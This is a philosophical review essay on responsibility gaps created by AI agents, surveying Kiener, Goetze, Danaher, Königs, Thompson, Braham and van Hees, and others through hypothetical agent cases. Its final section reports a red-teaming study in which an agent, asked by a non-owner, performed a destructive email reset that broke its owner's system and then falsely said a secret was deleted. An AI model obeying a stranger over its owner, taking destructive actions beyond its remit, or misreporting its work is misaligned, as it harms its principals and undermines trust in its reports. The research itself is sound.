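The developer's responsibility is harder to establish. Kiener says the obligation must concern particular types of harm, not a general duty to cause no harm. A company that builds driverless lorries knows that they may hit people, so its obligation is easy to specify. A general-purpose language model has no single activity with its own normal risks, and the engineers who trained this one may never have thought about boilers. Its developer may therefore not meet the second clause, even though the model made the mistake.

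**A dilemma about whom to ask.** Kiener thinks that when many people are responsible, it is impractical to hold all of them answerable, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He has suggested elsewhere that someone could volunteer by declaring themselves responsible. His own account also makes singling people out less arbitrary than he suggests. If the victims may properly begin with those who contributed most, the tenant's family can start with the association, which chose the agent and owed her a working boiler. Being asked first for an explanation is also a small burden compared with being the only one punished. The dilemma is more pressing when hundreds of people made similar contributions, as the staff of a large AI company may have.

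*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) observes that people in this debate mean different things by "responsibility". Sparrow was mainly asking who could deserve punishment, while Kiener asks who must explain and justify their conduct. Kiener could therefore be right that someone is answerable for a failure even if no one deserves punishment for it.

Kiener anticipates this objection. He points out that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody worries about that. He doubts that anyone would need blame as well once there is a fair and workable practice of answering for harms. People could still blame anyone an inquiry found at fault. He challenges defenders of the gap to say what else is missing.

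A reason for the decision that did the damage may still be missing. The lorry driver can explain every choice that led to the accident, because he made them all. In the housing case, no person made the crucial choice, which was to treat two households' repairs as one. The association can justify using the agent, and the officer can justify the request, but neither can say what justified the merger. A record of the agent's steps might show what caused it, but Kiener himself says a causal explanation is not an answer. The tenant's family would learn why people had delegated the task, but nobody could give them a reason for the mistake. That may be enough for them, just as the child's parents may accept that nobody chose to hit the child. Such an answer would be harder to accept from the army in Sparrow's example, whose weapon selected the surrendering soldiers as its targets.

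### Taking responsibility without deserving blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, draws a different conclusion from the same lorry driver example. Goetze argues that even if no one is to blame for what an autonomous system does, computing professionals must take responsibility for it by taking on some of the obligations that a blameworthy person would have had. Kiener, by contrast, thinks that people are already responsible once they meet his two clauses.

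Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Everyone expects the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they did not pour it. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood something about being parents. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The parents' past choices helped shape the child. The lorry driver is entangled with his own past self, because he cannot be sure what he might have done differently.

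Computing professionals are entangled with their systems in a similar way. They choose the training data, design the rewards that guide training and decide when it is finished, so their intentions affect what the system does even when it has learned its behaviour from data. They are also in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. Goetze argues that this explains why the duty is theirs, whereas a law or professional code that simply assigned it to them would seem arbitrary. When a system causes harm, they should apologise, offer what compensation they can, explain what happened and change the system so that it doesn't happen again.

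For the tenant, this may be more useful than an answer, because it includes practical help and a repair to the agent. It also covers the developer, whom Kiener's obligation clause may miss. The engineers' choices influenced how the agent handles similar-looking records, whether or not they considered boilers.

But Goetze also holds that the reasons for taking responsibility grow stronger as the connection matters more to someone's identity. That is plausible for parents, but it would also mean that an engineer who takes pride in the work owes the tenant more than a colleague who wrote the same code and thinks of it as just a job. A second difficulty is that if entanglement comes from uncertainty about whose agency was at work, better records of who did what should weaken the duty, even though they seem to make it easier to say what each person owes. Goetze, following Susan Wolf, could reply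 that such uncertainty is a fact of human life that no record will remove.

Goetze accepts Matthias's conclusion about blame and argues only that someone may still be obliged to act when no one is to blame.

### Whether the concept is at fault

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, compares philosophers' definitions of responsibility gaps, concludes that the concept is defective, and proposes replacing it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. Veluwenkamp argues that these concepts give better guidance for assigning blame and for designing and overseeing artificial agents.

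Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, had already called the older concept "incoherent". Their 2023 division of harms suggests one way to understand the charge. A gap is supposed to be a case where blame is appropriate but no one is an appropriate target. But blame isn't appropriate for a blameless harm, and where blame is appropriate, there must be someone it is appropriate to blame. A defender of the concept can avoid the contradiction by separating the need for a responsible person from the existence of one, since a school can need a head teacher while nobody holds the post.

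The epistemic concept works well in the housing case. At first, the tenant's family doesn't know whether anyone made a mistake. The agent's log and the contractor's records then show how the two jobs became one. That resolves the difficulty, and the verdict is that no one is to blame.

Whether there is also a problem of control depends on the standard. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. The agent meets this standard, since it made fewer mistakes than the staff. Their 2024 article compares the causal control that a machine exercises with the moral control that it should have or imitate. The agent arguably fails this second standard, because a considerate person would have telephoned an 81-year-old before removing her boiler repair from the calendar in January. This suggests a useful design change without requiring anyone to be at fault.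 But neither of the new concepts covers the family's complaint that someone ought to answer to them, so the proposal would need to be combined with an account like Kiener's or Goetze's. Others would dissolve the concept of a responsibility gap differently. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda 2025), for instance, reduces it to the problem of many hands and to collective agency.

Himmelreich and Köhler think that philosophers have argued over whether gaps exist without enough attention to what the words mean. Whether responsibility requires control, for example, is partly a choice about how to make an imprecise concept more precise. They want philosophers to make that choice by asking what the concept is for. Two of the functions they name are tracking what people deserve and giving people incentives. This approach need not favour finding someone responsible. Judged by those two functions,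 a well-designed concept of responsibility would apply to nobody in the housing association's case, because the association doesn't deserve blame for a sensible decision, and an incentive to add more checks would be wasteful if the checks weren't worth their cost.

### Being responsible and holding people responsible

Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement to an older one about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. On one view, a person is responsible because they had certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, and others should hold them responsible only if they did. Resentment is at best a fairly reliable sign that the person had those capacities. On the opposing view, which many philosophers find in P. F. Strawson, resentment and similar reactions make someone responsible.

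Oimann and Tollon examined the language of seven authors and found three combinations of starting point and conclusion. Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities and conclude that there is a gap. Himmelreich, John Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld also start from capacities but deny the gap. Mark Coeckelbergh and Daniel Tigard start from the practice of holding people responsible and also deny the gap. None of the seven starts from practice and believes in a gap. Oimann and Tollon think this pattern explains why the two sides have made so little progress, since each is answering a different question.

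Seven authors is a small sample, and Danaher's placement is doubtful. Himmelreich and Köhler quote him for a clear statement of the argument for responsibility gaps, whereas Oimann and Tollon count him as a sceptic because his own worry was about the lack of anyone to punish. The diagnosis does help to place Tigard (2020), whose *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He argues that practices of responsibility are flexible and include several responses, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a sanction, so the failure of one response does not show that responsibility is missing. His argument does not rest on foreseeable risk.

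On the first view, whether anyone is responsible in the housing case depends on whether anyone had enough control and knowledge. The second view starts from the family's anger at the association. That anger cannot settle the question by itself, because people might also start resenting very young children, and this would not make the children responsible. Defenders of the second view therefore add that a reaction must be *fitting*. Once the family learns how careful the association was, resentment no longer seems fitting, but asking for an explanation still does. The two views end up closer than their starting points suggest, because on both the family can ask for an explanation even though no one is to blame.

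The two approaches differ more over the agent itself. Oimann and Tollon cite a growing number of psychological studies in which people attribute moral responsibility to robots and other machines. Someone who starts from capacities can call this a mistake, since the machine lacks the capacities that responsibility requires, but must then explain why people's reactions are wrong about machines if they are right about other people. The evidence is a bigger problem for someone who starts from practice. If the tenant's family blamed the agent, Tigard and Coeckelbergh could not simply reply that it lacks the right capacities. They would have to explain why anger can be fitting toward a person but not toward the agent.

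## What is missing when no one is to blame, and whether it matters

The tenant's family can ask for an explanation even if they have no one to blame, so losing blame does not mean losing every kind of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four. They write about driverless cars, medical diagnosis and welfare software, but AI agents can create the same gaps, and hypothetical cases can show each gap occurring without the other three.

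A *culpability gap* exists when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The housing case would be a pure example if the log showed that the agent merged the two boiler repairs because the address, fault and week appeared to match, which is the test the housing officer would have used. The association could then explain to the family why the agent merged the repairs and why the association used an agent. An ombudsman could question the association and order changes, and all the staff would have understood their duties and carried them out, so the case would lack only a guilty person.

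A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own conduct to those who ask, whether the question is friendly or accusing. A physiotherapist at a private clinic might use an agent to plan her patients' exercises. The agent drops swimming from a patient's plan. She notices and puts it back before he misses a session, but he asks why the clinic wanted him to stop. Neither she nor the developer knows. No one is to blame, because no harm was done. The clinic holds no public power, and the physiotherapist did her duty by checking, but she still can't explain advice that went out in her name.

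A *public accountability gap* exists when people who exercise public power don't have to explain themselves to a forum of the kind Bovens describes. Imagine a contractor's agent processes benefit claims for a city council and, despite careful testing, wrongly closes forty of them overnight. The contractor's engineers find the cause, reopen the claims before anyone misses a payment, and send each claimant a clear, honest explanation. A committee of elected councillors then asks the engineers to appear, but the contractor refuses. Under the contract, the committee cannot question the engineers, see the agent's instructions or impose a penalty.

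An *active responsibility gap* exists before any harm occurs, when people don't see that preventing it is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. Suppose a manager at a delivery company asks an agent to plan the fastest routes, sincerely believing that the software supplier is responsible for drivers' safety. The agent plans a fourteen-hour route with no break, and the driver falls asleep and crashes. Nobody had thought about rest breaks before the driver set off, though responsibility is easy to settle afterwards. The manager is to blame because she should have known better, she can explain what she asked for and why, and the safety regulator can question and fine her.

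These gaps have different causes, so closing one may leave another open. A model that everyone could inspect would help the physiotherapist, but it would give the councillors no power over the contractor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a single technical or legal fix is enough. They also point out that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn.

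Almost everyone would agree that it is bad when patients can't get reasons, councillors can't question a contractor or nobody thinks about drivers' rest. The dispute over whether responsibility gaps matter is mainly about culpability.

### The wish to punish someone

Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that having no one to punish is harder to put right than having no one to compensate the victims. The law can arrange compensation without finding fault, but it can't create a person who deserves punishment.

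Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want a punishment that fits the wrong. He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off. Others who said they favoured deterrence still punished according to what offenders deserved. As autonomous machines do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish someone for it. The machines lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Danaher thinks their makers deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, which excludes ordinary negligence. Even when the makers are to blame, their blame may be too slight to match the harm, and large teams would share it. The *retribution gap* is the mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it.

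A believer in retribution could reply that nothing is wrong, because no one who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, so how much the gap matters depends on what people do with their anger. He predicts two harms.

One harm is scapegoating. Courts might stretch the law to punish programmers unfairly, or manufacturers might steer anger towards their machines. Danaher cites studies in which people blamed a robot less when it explained what it was doing or looked less human. A company could therefore shift blame onto its machines by making them more humanlike and less open about what they are doing. The PocketOS agent's apology shows how easily a machine can attract blame even if no one designed it to. The other harm is a loss of trust in the law. If courts keep finding no one to punish, people may stop respecting them and take revenge themselves.

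Danaher also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, who could use such cases to argue for a system that aims to reduce harm. This is in tension with the fear about trust, because the opportunity exists only if people's intuitions about punishment can change, and the fear is weaker if they can.

The research he relies on also counts partly against him, because it found that people adjust punishment to how blameworthy someone is. If so, the tenant's family should want less punishment once they learn that everyone was careful. Anger would last mainly where people can't find out what happened or don't believe what they are told, so a good explanation may greatly narrow the retribution gap.

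### If careless people are still to blame

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who find these gaps alarming to specify when the gaps occur and explain why they are bad.

On his definition, a gap exists only if the system's autonomy is why no one can justly be blamed. An engineer who sends out a driverless vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is clearly to blame if it injures bystanders, even though she could not have predicted what it would do. Gaps can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs says that people who believe in gaps have yet to describe the careful conduct that a machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse. The housing case is one attempt. If a clerk had merged the bookings, the family could have asked whether the clerk was careless, but because an agent did it, there is no one they can ask that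 about. Königs could reply that the association is excused because it was careful, and that the agent's autonomy adds nothing to the excuse.

The second challenge is aimed at the fear, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that even when there is a responsibility gap, anyone who was careless still faces blame, a moral duty to pay for the damage, and punishment, so the incentives to take care survive. He adds, more tentatively, that compensation might be possible even when no one is to blame, because it may be just to make people pay for damage they caused through no fault of their own.

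The point about incentives is correct in principle, but it depends on being able to tell whether someone was careful. Königs concedes that this is difficult with new and unpredictable technology, and that some people will get less blame than they deserve. He treats this as a problem of knowledge, because a responsible person exists even if no one can identify them. But a developer deciding how much to spend on testing will respond to the chance of being found out, so one who is to blame but can't be identified may feel as little pressure as one who isn't to blame.

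Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think society can accept blameless failures from machines too, provided the risk is as low as technology allows and is fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then set the standard by which others judge them. They note that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical malpractice. They also doubt that such a standard would push engineers to improve on existing technology.

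Königs also answers Sparrow, who held that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death. Königs argues that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building a monument or observing a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message. This is a fair reply if respect is only symbolic, but Sparrow also thought that relatives were entitled to know who was responsible and why, which they could not learn from a monument. This is a demand for answerability, which may be possible even when no one is to blame.

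Königs finds it odd to want more guilt in the world so that people frustrated at having no one to blame can have someone to resent. This answers the claim that their frustration is bad in itself, but not Danaher's worry about what frustrated people might do. Königs can only hope that punishing those who were careless will satisfy them.

### Is a harmless gap a contradiction?

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but denies that they are much of a problem. Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) that no one can consistently hold both views. A hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but a calamity must trouble somebody, because the word implies loss. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" also implies something bad, because responsibility is good and a gap is its absence. If Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", no one could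 have said that it exists but isn't a problem.

As a reply to Königs, this begs the question, because nothing in his definition implies that a gap is bad. He anticipated the move in a footnote, writing that if badness were part of the definition, he would simply say that there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne quotes the remark and says he would count that as progress, but only the vocabulary would have changed. The tenant would still have fallen ill through no one's fault, and people could still disagree about whether having no one to blame made things worse. The exchange lends some support to Veluwenkamp's view that the concept is defective.

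Champagne has another argument that depends less on the word. He reasons that if being able to assign responsibility is good, then being unable to assign it is bad. This doesn't follow when there is no responsibility to assign. It is good that courts can convict murderers, but an inquest that finds a death was accidental has not failed. He also says that the gap is at least a philosophical problem, like the relation between mind and body. That is true, but a philosophical problem is not necessarily a loss to anyone other than philosophers.

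Königs expects engineers to foresee and limit the risks, but Champagne objects that no one can do this for a machine that makes its own decisions. He compares such a machine to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose where to go. A police officer who fired it could not be blamed for the direction they took, but could be blamed for firing it. Champagne himself suggests either not releasing such machines or making the people who release them answerable. He also says that only autonomy resembling free will creates a gap, and that no one has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. By that standard, today's agents create no gaps. Neither does Matthias's lift, which has nothing like free will, although Champagne relies on it as well.

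### Choices for which no one should be blamed

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. He means gaps in responsibility for *tragic choices*, in which two obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. Suppose the housing association has one heating engineer on duty on a freezing night and two broken boilers, one in the flat of an 81-year-old and the other in a flat with a newborn. Whoever decides where to send the engineer will fail one of the households.

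Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. They say that no one can have a duty to do the impossible, or that comparing the consequences carefully will show which duty is the real one. Danaher answers, following Bernard Williams, that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false stops believing it, but someone who wants two incompatible holidays and picks one may go on wanting the other. Similarly, a dispatcher who sends the engineer to the baby will still feel that she owed the older tenant something.

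According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, they pass it to someone else, or they make it and live with the guilt and blame. The blame is often unfair, because the opposite choice would also have wronged someone. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users from seeing traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine could make the choice without distress, but this relieves people only if they accept a responsibility gap, in which no one blames whoever delegated the choice.

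Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral judgement. Even so, it seems people could use the argument to evade responsibility. He discusses the charge of "agency laundering", or using a machine to obscure one's own responsibility. The critics who coined the phrase applied it to Facebook, which had pointed to the complexity of its advertising system after it facilitated antisemitic adverts. Danaher replies that if no one should have been held responsible for a tragic choice, there is no responsibility to obscure. To stop companies from misusing this defence, he wants open discussion before anyone hands such a decision to a machine, and insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

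The reply works only if the choice really was tragic, and a company trying to avoid blame would say it was. The dispatcher did face a tragic choice, but the association had earlier decided to employ only one engineer on winter nights, perhaps to save money. Handing the dispatcher's choice to an agent could draw attention away from that decision. Open discussion would help if it covered staffing as well as software. But Danaher weakens this safeguard when he answers another objection, that machines make trade-offs more explicit and so increase the burden of choosing. He says designers can leave it unclear how a system weighs competing considerations, which would also suit a company with something to hide.

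The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce responsibility for it, so a hospital board that lets a machine allocate its budget is as responsible for the result as if it had decided itself. Danaher compares the machine to an arbitrator. Two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field may be right to call in an arbitrator, whose decision is then separate from theirs. This shows that people can give up some responsibility by delegating, but not that no one needs to have it, because the arbitrator is responsible for the ruling and can give reasons for it.

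The argument shows that people should not blame the dispatcher, and that an agent might spare her some distress. It supports accepting a culpability gap in such cases. But the older tenant's family would still have good reason to ask how the association decides who waits in the cold.

### Declaring oneself responsible

Kiener later concluded that AI creates too much responsibility, but in 2022 he granted for the sake of argument that it creates some gaps, and asked whether a person could fill one simply by declaring that they take responsibility. Some declarations do change what people owe each other. A patient's consent permits an operation, and a promise creates a new duty. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a *normative power*. In his book about the lorry driver, Kiener (2025) presents taking responsibility as one of these powers.

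Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had already proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener objects that such a declaration can't fill a culpability gap. If the commander is not at fault, blame doesn't fit her, and accepting it doesn't change that. If she is at fault, she is already to blame and the declaration adds nothing.

Kiener thinks taking responsibility can create answerability, even after the harm has occurred. He starts from the idea that a promise gives the person who receives it control over someone else's duty, including the power to cancel it. People who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being *owed* an explanation. In the housing case, the developer may owe the family nothing, but if its head of engineering takes responsibility, the family can insist on an explanation and an apology, or decline them. They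 also know whom to ask. Only someone involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way, because a stranger's declaration would mean nothing to the family and might insult them.

Kiener argues that the declaration adds something even if anyone who can help the family already has a duty to do so. That general duty would not include a duty to apologise, because a real apology admits responsibility. The declaration also turns a vague duty into a definite one that belongs to a particular person. Kiener concedes that people may choose not to make the declaration, so gaps may stay open. An employer could reduce this problem by making answerability a condition of certain jobs.

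A declaration means less when it comes from a company with little to lose. On Kiener's account, it could still create a duty to explain and apologise. But the family would need some way to enforce that duty, because a company could publish "we take full responsibility" and then send the family a page of generalities. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that liability may not be a strong incentive for companies that can easily afford to pay, and a bare declaration costs even less. A declaration also cannot supply a reason for the merger if no one had one, or excuse a careless employee. It may do harm if people stop asking who did what because the company has already accepted responsibility.

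Champagne argues that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences. A developer could, for example, commit in advance to giving injured people the agent's full log, cooperating with an outside inquiry and withdrawing the agent until the inquiry ends. The family could then check the developer's explanation against the evidence, and everyone could see if the developer broke its commitment.

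## Responsibility spread across many people and agents

Even a complete log may only show that many people each contributed a little to a failure. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were software bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

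The problem of many hands differs from Matthias's gap, in which no one had enough control or knowledge to be responsible. With many hands, several people may have had both, but their responsibility is divided and hard to trace. PocketOS mostly fits this description, since Crane, Cursor and Railway could each have taken a precaution that would have saved the database. The housing association's case doesn't, because the records show what everyone did and no one was careless.

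Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that investigators often give up too early on identifying responsible individuals. Suppose any of five engineers would have approved a dangerous release. The one who did can say that another would have approved it anyway. If that excuse works for one engineer, it works for all five, and no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other action been enough to produce the outcome. He also rejects the excuse that an executive could not have foreseen a particular mistake. An executive who rewards a drilling crew for finishing quickly should know that the crew will probably neglect safety somewhere.

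Thompson concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a banking crisis can exceed the combined wrongdoing of the individuals involved. He proposes appointing overseers to monitor how an organisation makes decisions and change the arrangements that make failure more likely. If they neglect this job, they are clearly to blame. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

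### Many hands or one company

Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI is really one of two older problems. Depending on how one conceives of AI agency, it is either a problem of many hands or one that requires us to stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that a collective can be responsible. The housing case is not a problem of many hands, so the argument there depends on collective responsibility.

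List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends that idea for organised groups, such as companies, that qualify as moral agents. He holds that such a group can be responsible for its actions in addition to its members, which may avoid a gap when the members' responsibility falls short of the harm. This would help with Thompson's oil spill, but less with the tenant who lost her heating, because the association as a whole was careful too and is no more to blame than its staff.

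In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares companies with AI systems, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that building moral agents is too demanding a condition and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability fills a gap only if there is already good reason to hold the receiving group responsible. That seems right, because a contract can require a company to pay without making it blameworthy.

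### A change that most reviewers would refuse

Suppose a company lets a coding agent change its payments software only after three reviewing agents have each voted on two questions: is the change safe, and did someone with the proper authority request it? The change goes ahead if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| Reviewer | Is it safe? | Is it authorised? | Would this reviewer allow the change? |
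| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The change goes ahead, although B and C, two of the three reviewers, would have rejected it in a single vote on the change itself. The table also supports List's claim that a group's position is not just a summary of its members' positions.

The philosopher Philip Pettit used a stronger version of this puzzle. In this example, it would add a third question, whether the company could undo the change. If only A answers no, each question still has a two-to-one majority for yes, but every reviewer now opposes the change. Pettit concluded that no individual is responsible for such a decision. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this a problem of "no hands" and argue that both Pettit and Thompson are too quick to infer that individual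 responsibility falls short.

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) defines a "responsibility void" as an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Under its test, a person is responsible for an outcome if they could act autonomously, contributed causally to it, and had a reasonable alternative that made such a contribution less likely. If we treat the reviewers as people, all three meet this test. B's vote on safety, for example, helped produce a majority, and B could have voted no on both questions. Pettit's void arises only if we rule out this kind of strategic voting as unreasonable.

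There is a good reason to forbid software reviewers from voting dishonestly. The company wants the safety vote to show whether a change is safe, and the safety record would be useless if a reviewer called safe changes unsafe to block them for some other reason. If B must report honestly, B had no acceptable way to stop the change. The person to question is then whoever decided to count the votes question by question. Thompson wants an overseer to review this kind of decision.

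Other voids arise even when everyone is honest. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither could have made this less likely by choosing the other place. But they could have agreed on a place beforehand, so whether there is a void depends on how far back one looks, as it did with the driver with epilepsy.

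Even without a void, people may be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees call this *fragmentation*. In the table, A and B are responsible for the finding that the change was safe, while A and C are responsible for the finding that it was authorised. They proved that if there are at least three possible outcomes, such as the four possible pairs of findings here, a decision procedure that never allows a void and never fragments responsibility must have a dictator, one person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. Without a dictator, some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation, but many actual decisions may produce neither.

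Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids, but they dislike that people can dispute how much each feature matters and that members with equal votes may end up with unequal responsibility. For reviewing agents, fragmentation looks more like an advantage. If the change fails because it was unsafe, the company should examine A and B and has no reason to retrain C. A dictator would be a single reviewer whose verdict always prevailed, which would defeat the purpose of having three.

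### Voting in turn

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever the others did. When the three reviewers vote simultaneously, none of them can guarantee that the change will be rejected, so no one is responsible for the bad outcome.

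Voting in turn can close this gap, because later voters know what earlier ones did. If the order is A, B, C, a majority has already voted that the change is safe when C votes, and the vote on authorisation is tied. C could stop the change by voting no on authorisation, so C alone is responsible, which is strange because C was the only reviewer that called the change unsafe. C's position also resembles a moral crumple zone, in which someone with little real control takes the blame for an automated system's failure. If the order is B, C, A, both C and A could have stopped the change. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion* and count it as a defect because each responsible party can blame the other.

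Having people decide in turn does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if a board and then the governor both support it. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, since the governor might have refused too, and the governor had no power to overrule the board. By Jiang and Naumov's test, neither is responsible for the execution. This is stronger evidence of a flaw in the test than of a real absence of responsibility, because the board's excuse is that someone else would have done the same, and Thompson was right to reject that excuse.

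In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who could have prevented such a gap. Suppose A and then B vote yes to both questions, so that C can no longer stop the change. Neither A nor B could have guaranteed that the change would fail, but either could have voted no on one question. C could then have blocked the change, and would have been responsible if it went ahead. A and B therefore have *second-order* responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible. For example, when nobody reviews a conference paper, the assigned reviewer is responsible, but if the organisers assigned no one, the conference chair has second-order responsibility.

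Jiang and Naumov proved that when *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower. This supports Thompson's proposal because it directs attention to people who could have made someone else clearly responsible. The result is harder to use in large systems. Three reviewers with four possible ballots each can vote in 64 ways, which a person could check by hand, but twenty reviewers can vote in more than a trillion ways. Jiang and Naumov also proved that checking a compactly written decision rule for gaps belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists expect to have no efficient general method.

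In these models, anything that chooses between actions can bear responsibility. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now. But C's owner did not choose how C would vote, so passing C's responsibility to the owner again raises Matthias's question of whether the owner had enough control.

### The Accountability Horizon

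Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that no division of responsibility can meet four conditions once AI agents in certain systems become autonomous enough:

- **Attributability:** only participants who affected the outcome receive a share of responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** no participant's share exceeds the probability with which that participant could predict the outcome.
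- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. In one hypothetical example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's response goes back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the share of its information that the supervisor cannot infer.

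Let *a* be the lowest autonomy score in the loop and *n* the number of participants, human and artificial. In this model, no participant can predict the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. Foreseeability therefore limits each participant's share of responsibility to 1 − *a*, and the total to *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For a loop of three participants, this threshold is about 0.67. A hypothetical trading system with a score of 0.621 falls just below it. If the score rises to 0.70, the shares can add up to at most 0.90, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

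The proof also makes the technical assumptions that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it does independently, that the loop settles into one stable state, and that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the mixture assumption can be relaxed. The theorem depends much more on foreseeability and completeness, two conditions that are implausible together.

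Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could predict the death with a probability of only one in six, so foreseeability limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, but there is no one else to take the rest. The two conditions conflict without any AI or feedback loop, yet nobody would say that five sixths of the responsibility is missing. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude such cases from their proof that acceptable divisions exist below the threshold, because they assume that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1. Completeness also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, which Kiener denies when he holds several people fully answerable for the same crash.

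The threshold also applies only if software can hold a share of the responsibility. In the medical example, the lowest score is 0.175, far below the threshold, but the physician's share can be at most 0.825, so the two AI models must take the rest. If software can't be responsible, this system already fails to meet the conditions. Larger loops also have higher thresholds, reaching 0.9 for a loop of ten, so adding participants makes it easier to assign all the responsibility. This is odd, because Thompson's problem is that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people are involved.

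Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's consistency, and no one has yet measured these autonomy scores in a real deployment. They also note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem therefore rules out one strict way of dividing responsibility among individuals, but gives little reason to think that accountability itself has a limit.

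### Agents that obey strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent deals with people other than its owner. They set up six agents on separate virtual machines with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run any command on their machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

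In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. The reset broke the email system that the agent's owner had spent a long time installing. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

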